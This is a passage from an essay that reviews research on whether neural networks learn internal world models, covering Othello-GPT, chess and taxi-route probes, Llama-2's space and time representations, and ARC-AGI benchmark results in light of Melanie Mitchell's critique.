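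The network seems to have learned one board format that doesn't depend on what the squares are called, which is good evidence of the abstraction that Mitchell found missing. Where the two rule sets disagreed about a square, a small circuit in the middle layers decided which rules to apply. By steering it, Chawla and colleagues could move the standard game's share of the probability on disputed moves from 48% to 68%, or down to 1%. But these networks had trained on millions of games under each set of rules. The experiment did not ask whether a network can adapt to rules it has never met, so it can't answer the 10×10 argument. (Mitchell commented on the analysis before publication.)

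Two other papers from 2026 also looked for structure beyond one label per square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* treats squares and colours in Othello-GPT as separate concepts that combine. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* found that on a task with explicit constraints, a network's representation followed the constraints instead of the individual cells.

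Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, released the same month as *MetaOthello*, got much worse results from chess. They trained 24 networks and tested them against an opponent that chose legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But one of these networks, trained on 10 million random games, was forced into an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% when the opponent played random legal moves. A network trained on 16 million human games did better, but the opponent's success rate against it rose from about 39% to 86% when games began with 60 random moves. Many of the networks also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games they had trained on.

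For chess, this clearly favours the heuristics reading. Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board their probes found had little influence on the network's moves. That conclusion is less certain because they probed the last layer, and a network may have finished using the board by then. Nanda's successful edits to Othello-GPT began in earlier layers.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), published in November, is the most recent test of whether Othello-GPT's activations register a broken rule. Cao and colleagues sorted illegal moves into three types: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves made out of turn. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three types. A simpler detector used only how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, and needed no labelled examples. Given a random illegal move and a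 random legal one, it scored the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The network therefore has information about the rules, not just the position. But a bag of heuristics could also supply that information, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses it, so the result is consistent with either a model or a collection of local rules.

### Arithmetic, taxi routes and orbits

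Mitchell mentions similar findings outside board games. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of individual neurons with activity recorded during a different problem and checked whether the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most correct answers. Of these neurons, 91% matched a simple pattern. One, for example, fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, neurons like this each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer.

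Turning off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant sums by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. This is the clearest case of a bag of heuristics in real language models. Nikankin and colleagues note, however, that these models read a number like 226 as a single token, so they could not easily use the column-by-column method that children learn.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time, and a probe could read its current intersection from the activations in 91% of cases. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same next turns, but for this network they did so only 10% of the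 time. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the directions of another network, trained on random walks, and found that it contained impossible streets and flyovers.

They also tested detours, by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with a random legal one. They ran the same test on the two original Othello networks. The table gives the share of routes or games that stayed valid:

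| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% of moves | 50% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship Othello | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Random Othello | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The last row is awkward for Mitchell's argument because the version of Othello-GPT that the students described as a bag of heuristics was hardly affected. It also recognised, 98% of the time, that different openings led to the same board. Whatever local rules it uses are not brittle within ordinary Othello, so her argument has to rest on changes to the game itself.

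The taxi networks may have more of a map than the reconstruction suggested. In September, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used interventions to show that a network uses an internal map to choose turns. When the network confused two intersections, they often allowed the same turns, so the mistake caused no immediate problem.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested adaptation more directly. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The equations that best fitted the network's answers were nonsense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In one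 sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

The same study gave Othello networks a small new task in which every board had a random label. A network that had learned to treat its input as a board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. The trained networks tended to group together boards that had the same legal moves. This supports Mitchell, because knowledge of the board did not help with a new task. However, these networks were apparently weaker players than Othello-GPT, since their top choice was legal only about 90% of the time.

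### Would tighter limits produce more abstract models?

Mitchell thinks people probably use heuristics too, but can't learn nearly as many as a large network. She guesses that limits on working memory, processing speed and energy, together with a complex, changing environment, force people to form abstract models. Machines might need similar constraints. She offers no evidence for this, and the later results are mixed.

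In Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study, recurrent networks did better than transformers at the simple task of tracking a position along a line. Recurrent networks must compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, whereas transformers can look back at every token. The result fits Mitchell's guess, but the recurrent networks had no clear advantage at Othello. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that how far back a transformer could look determined which model of planetary motion it learned. The detour results suggest that the variety of training routes matters at least as much as the size of the network. Two of the taxi networks had 1.5 billion weights each, but only the one trained on random walks, rather than near-shortest routes, coped with detours.

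To test this properly, researchers could train networks of several sizes and memory lengths on the same Othello games, changing the rules during training for some of them. The students had already suggested varying the size, because Othello-GPT seemed much too large for its task. Researchers could then compare networks that play ordinary Othello equally well, counting the local rules in each and measuring how many games each needs to learn the 10×10 version. If Mitchell is right, the more constrained networks should have fewer rules and adapt faster. If they have just as many rules and adapt no faster, such constraints are not enough to produce abstraction in networks, though they might still do so in people.

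## Does the evidence carry over to large language models?

Mitchell had raised this question before she wrote the posts. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (2023), a column for *Science*, she called the first Othello-GPT result "a fascinating proof of principle", because it showed that training on sequences of tokens can produce a useful internal representation of a simple world. But she saw "a chasm" between that result and Sutskever's claim that ChatGPT had learned a usable model of the real world and the people in it. Even for Othello, she wrote, a humanlike world model would do much more than represent the board. It would also:

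- include the rules of the game
- make it possible to reason about strategy
- help the system respond to moves very different from those in its training
- help it adapt to new variations of the game
- help it explain its knowledge and decisions to others

Othello-GPT could not have passed some of these tests. Its main version learned from random legal moves, so nothing in its training rewarded strategy, and it can't explain anything because it can output only the names of squares. A chatbot can at least attempt all the tests, but its internal workings are much harder to examine.

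The Othello researchers also had two advantages over researchers who study large language models. First, a list of Othello moves determines what is on every square, whereas a text leaves out most of the situation it describes and may be false. Second, they knew they were looking for the state of 64 squares. Nobody has a complete list of what to look for in a model of the real world, so researchers have mostly looked for one kind of fact at a time.

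### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world. They mainly studied Llama-2, Meta's family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models the names of about 40,000 places and saved the activations for the last token of each name. Then they trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those activations. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and trained similar probes to predict three kinds of dates.

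The table gives the results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect.

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe (R²) | Nonlinear probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
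| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes did no better overall, so Mitchell's objection to the first Othello probes has less force here. But even a linear probe can put together a map that the network lacks. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. A probe could then compute:

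latitude ≈ Σ λ꜀m꜀

Here m꜀ is 1 if the place is in country c and 0 otherwise, and λ꜀ is the latitude of the middle of that country, which the probe has learned from its own training examples. This probe would put Lille and Marseille on the same spot in central France, and it would still score well on a world map, even though the information about where countries are would be only in the probe.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training. They measured how often the probe put another place closer to a city's true location than the city itself. For the largest model, this error rose from 7.1% to 16.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has coordinates of its own, since a hierarchy of regions that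 ignored national borders could produce the same result.

### Is it a map, and does the model use it?

Counts of which words appear near each other could probably produce some of this. Marseille, for example, appears near Nice in text far more often than near Osaka. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered the rough relative positions of cities from such counts, and a 2012 study that did something similar for Middle-earth using *The Lord of the Rings*. The city studies covered only a few hundred well-known places and found fairly weak correlations. The Llama-2 probes did well on many more places, and their accuracy rose through the first half of the layers, which suggests that those layers help compute the coordinates. A fair comparison would train the same probes on word counts for the same 40,000 places.

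Mitchell's ranking doesn't depend on how that comparison would come out. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* groups simple co-occurrence spaces with the place-name findings, as the claimed world models most like maps. This seems right, because Andreas ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer, whatever their origin. Coordinates are enough to work out which of two ports is further north, but not what would happen to the ports' trade if a river silted up. Gurnee and Tegmark largely agree, describing coordinates as basic ingredients of a world model but not a causal model in their own right.

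There is less evidence that the network uses its map than there was for Othello-GPT. In the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They had the model complete a sentence about when a famous work was written, and fixing the neuron at different values could change the decade the model predicted. In another test, they turned off a neuron that tracked location, and the probability the model gave to "Europe" as the end of a sentence about Mount Etna fell to about a seventh of what it had been.

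That sentence was among the ten on which the model's predictions worsened most when the neuron was removed, so it doesn't show the typical effect. Gurnee and Tegmark also did not move a city on the internal map to see whether the model's answers about the city's climate and neighbours changed to match. That test would be equivalent to editing a disc in Othello-GPT.

### Keeping track of a story

Mitchell ranks "situation models" higher. These track who is doing what in a story. Suppose Ana puts a key in a box and carries the box to the kitchen. A reader can infer that the key is now in the kitchen. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who found that linear probes could extract this kind of changing information from a language model's activations at different points in a text.

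Mitchell compares situation models to orreries because they follow some changes but contain no causal knowledge about the wider world. A situation model could place the key in the kitchen. Working out where the key would be if the box had a hole in the bottom would take something more like a simulator. Current chatbots can easily answer that question, but a right answer doesn't show that the chatbot simulated anything, because people have written a great deal about things falling through holes.

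The tracking may also be less reliable than the models' prose suggests. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says that a chatbot can write a coherent short story but often fails, in strange ways, to answer questions about it. She gives no figures and doesn't say which models she and her collaborators tested, so it is unclear how far this applies to the best current models.

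### A world that exists only in the prompt

Llama-2 is more than three years old, and its training text contained the locations of famous cities many times. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of memorisation by inventing small worlds.

The simplest version of the experiment assigned 16 fruits to the squares of a 4×4 grid. The model saw only a list of fruits from a random walk, in which each fruit was next to the previous one on the grid. It then saw a few pairs, such as lime and fig, in which the second fruit was two squares to the right of the first, and had to complete a new pair. The arrangement was different each time, so the model could not have learned it in training.

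The models built the map but made little use of it. A linear probe could tell from the activations which fruits were neighbours, yet the models did poorly on the task. They did better when the prompt began with solved examples from other grids of the same shape, with the fruit arranged differently. This held for nine models from seven families. The examples hardly changed how well the probe could read the map of the current grid, but they changed where the map was in the activations and how much the model relied on it. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than erasing an equal number of random directions, and this difference was larger when the model had seen solved examples.

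This is relevant to Mitchell's question about what inside a network uses a model. The network already contained the map, but at first its later layers apparently didn't use it. So a successful probe can make a network look more capable than it is, and a network that fails a task may still contain a representation that it would use with a better prompt. For any given question, a language model may or may not use the coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark found.

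The study's main experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the best current systems. Matsutani and colleagues say that some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers. A representation of a fixed grid of fruit is still only a map, so this newer evidence doesn't move language models further up Andreas's ranking.

### The case for understanding

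The most developed reply to the sceptics is Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that understanding consists in grasping connections, and that studies of networks' inner workings have found three kinds of understanding.

The first kind of understanding is conceptual. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, researchers found a direction in the activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they turned it up to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. The second kind is understanding of the state of the world, and Othello-GPT is the main example. Beckmann and Queloz add that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so the grid of the board is visible in the activations. They did not test whether the network uses this layout.

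The highest kind is a grasp of principles. Their example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For 55 + 71, the total is 126 and the answer is 13. The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles with the standard formula:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gave each possible answer c a score that was, in essence:

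score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k takes five different values. When c is 13, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns for every k. Each cosine is then 1, and no other answer scores as high. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned this method, which worked on sums outside those examples. It switched only when training penalised large weights, which fits Mitchell's guess that constraints push learners towards abstract models.

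That is the kind of compact, general method Mitchell asks for, but it comes from a one-layer network that learned nothing else. In full-sized language models, Beckmann and Queloz find "a motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from plain memorisation to general procedures. The better mechanisms don't always determine the output. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly detects whether a conclusion follows from two premises, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises sound absurd.

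Beckmann and Queloz reply directly to Mitchell's point about heuristics. They accept that language models have had trouble with fluid understanding, their term for finding new principles on the spot. But they argue that a procedure a network learned in training, such as one for modular addition, can still be crystallized understanding. This is a fair reply to the claim that networks understand nothing, but it is weaker against Mitchell, because her example of a 10×10 board is about adapting to something new.

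In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn proposes a less demanding standard, under which a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to its subject in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. Othello-GPT meets this standard, but Freeborn expects most networks' understanding to be "fractured", or spread over many pieces that each work locally. Freeborn also declines to conclude that language models meet the standard. That would first require evidence that they understand language in this sense, and then different evidence that understanding language gives them an understanding of the world.

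Mitchell could accept most of these findings, since both the motley mix and the fractured pieces resemble her bag of heuristics. She and Freeborn disagree about how compact a model has to be. Freeborn requires only that it be more compact than a list of every case, and treats anything beyond that as a matter of degree. Mitchell wants something closer to the modular-addition circuit.

Benjamin Spiegel's 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* builds on Mitchell's argument. Spiegel thinks language models are more likely to learn bags of heuristics for predicting tokens than a model of the physical world. The essay also treats Othello as a misleading test case, because people can play it entirely with symbols, unlike physical tasks such as sweeping a floor. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about physical skills from a board game. It applies less to the rest of Sutskever's claim, which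 was largely about people and their motives, because people write about those all the time.

### Mitchell's position in 2026

Mitchell's view had changed little by March 2026, when she told Benjamin Riley in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026) that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty requires a world model or a collection of them. She did not think language models had "that kind of capacity" yet. Unlike Spiegel, she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient.

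In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June, Mitchell argued from the models' mistakes. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse. Mitchell concludes that whatever world models these systems have, if any, "are not like ours".

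The mistakes support that conclusion, but it is a modest one. An internal model could be very unlike a person's and still be causal, abstract and computationally efficient. We also can't tell from errors on word problems whether the language model lacked the right representation or, as with the grids of fruit, had one and failed to use it. Newer models have since outperformed the ones behind the Apple results.

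By August she was less sure how to frame the question. In an interview for Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded her of a remark from about five years earlier, that machines could not transfer their brilliance to anything outside their training. Mitchell answered that language models are now "trained on everything", so in a sense they don't have to transfer anything. She no longer knew how to talk about transfer in a field like mathematics, where so much of what people know is available as text or video. This makes her own criterion hard to apply, because nobody can test whether a model adapts to something new without knowing what is new to it.

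### Games that the player has never seen

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to solve that problem. Its game-like environments are new to the player, who has to work out how each one behaves by playing. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all the environments and that frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

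In ARC-AGI-2, an older test in the series, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Beckmann and Queloz used the ARC puzzles as their main evidence that language models lack fluid understanding. That evidence is out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that current systems are as brittle as the Breakout network, since GPT-6.2 Astra could handle entire games that were new to it, not just a paddle in a new place. Mitchell's remarks to Riley about novelty fit the ARC-AGI-3 scores from that month but not the November scores, at least for games like these.

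The gap between 70.3% and 100% is harder to interpret. Mitchell distinguishes competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given test. The perfect score suggests that the system has the competence and that something about the standard setup gets in its way. But the adapted setup may also do part of the work, for example by helping the model keep track of what it has tried, and then some of the credit belongs to the setup. The games may also have been less novel in November than in March, because developers had had eight months to train on others of the same kind. (A person who has played a lot of video games has a similar advantage.)

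None of this shows how the system handles a new game. It might represent the rules in its activations and use them to predict what each move will do. It might write its guesses about the rules into its working notes and reread them, in which case much of its model of the game is in the text rather than the network. Or it might have a very large stock of heuristics about how games tend to work, which together cover almost anything a designer is likely to invent.

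Mitchell told Quanta that she hopes mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, will eventually explain what these systems can do and which mistakes they are likely to make. She doesn't think anyone has found the right way to do it yet. For ARC-AGI-3, researchers could repeat Nanda's experiment on a game the model has just learned. They would look for a rule of the game in the activations, edit it, and check whether the model then plays by the edited rule. They could also block or alter the model's notes to find out how much of its knowledge of the game is stored there.
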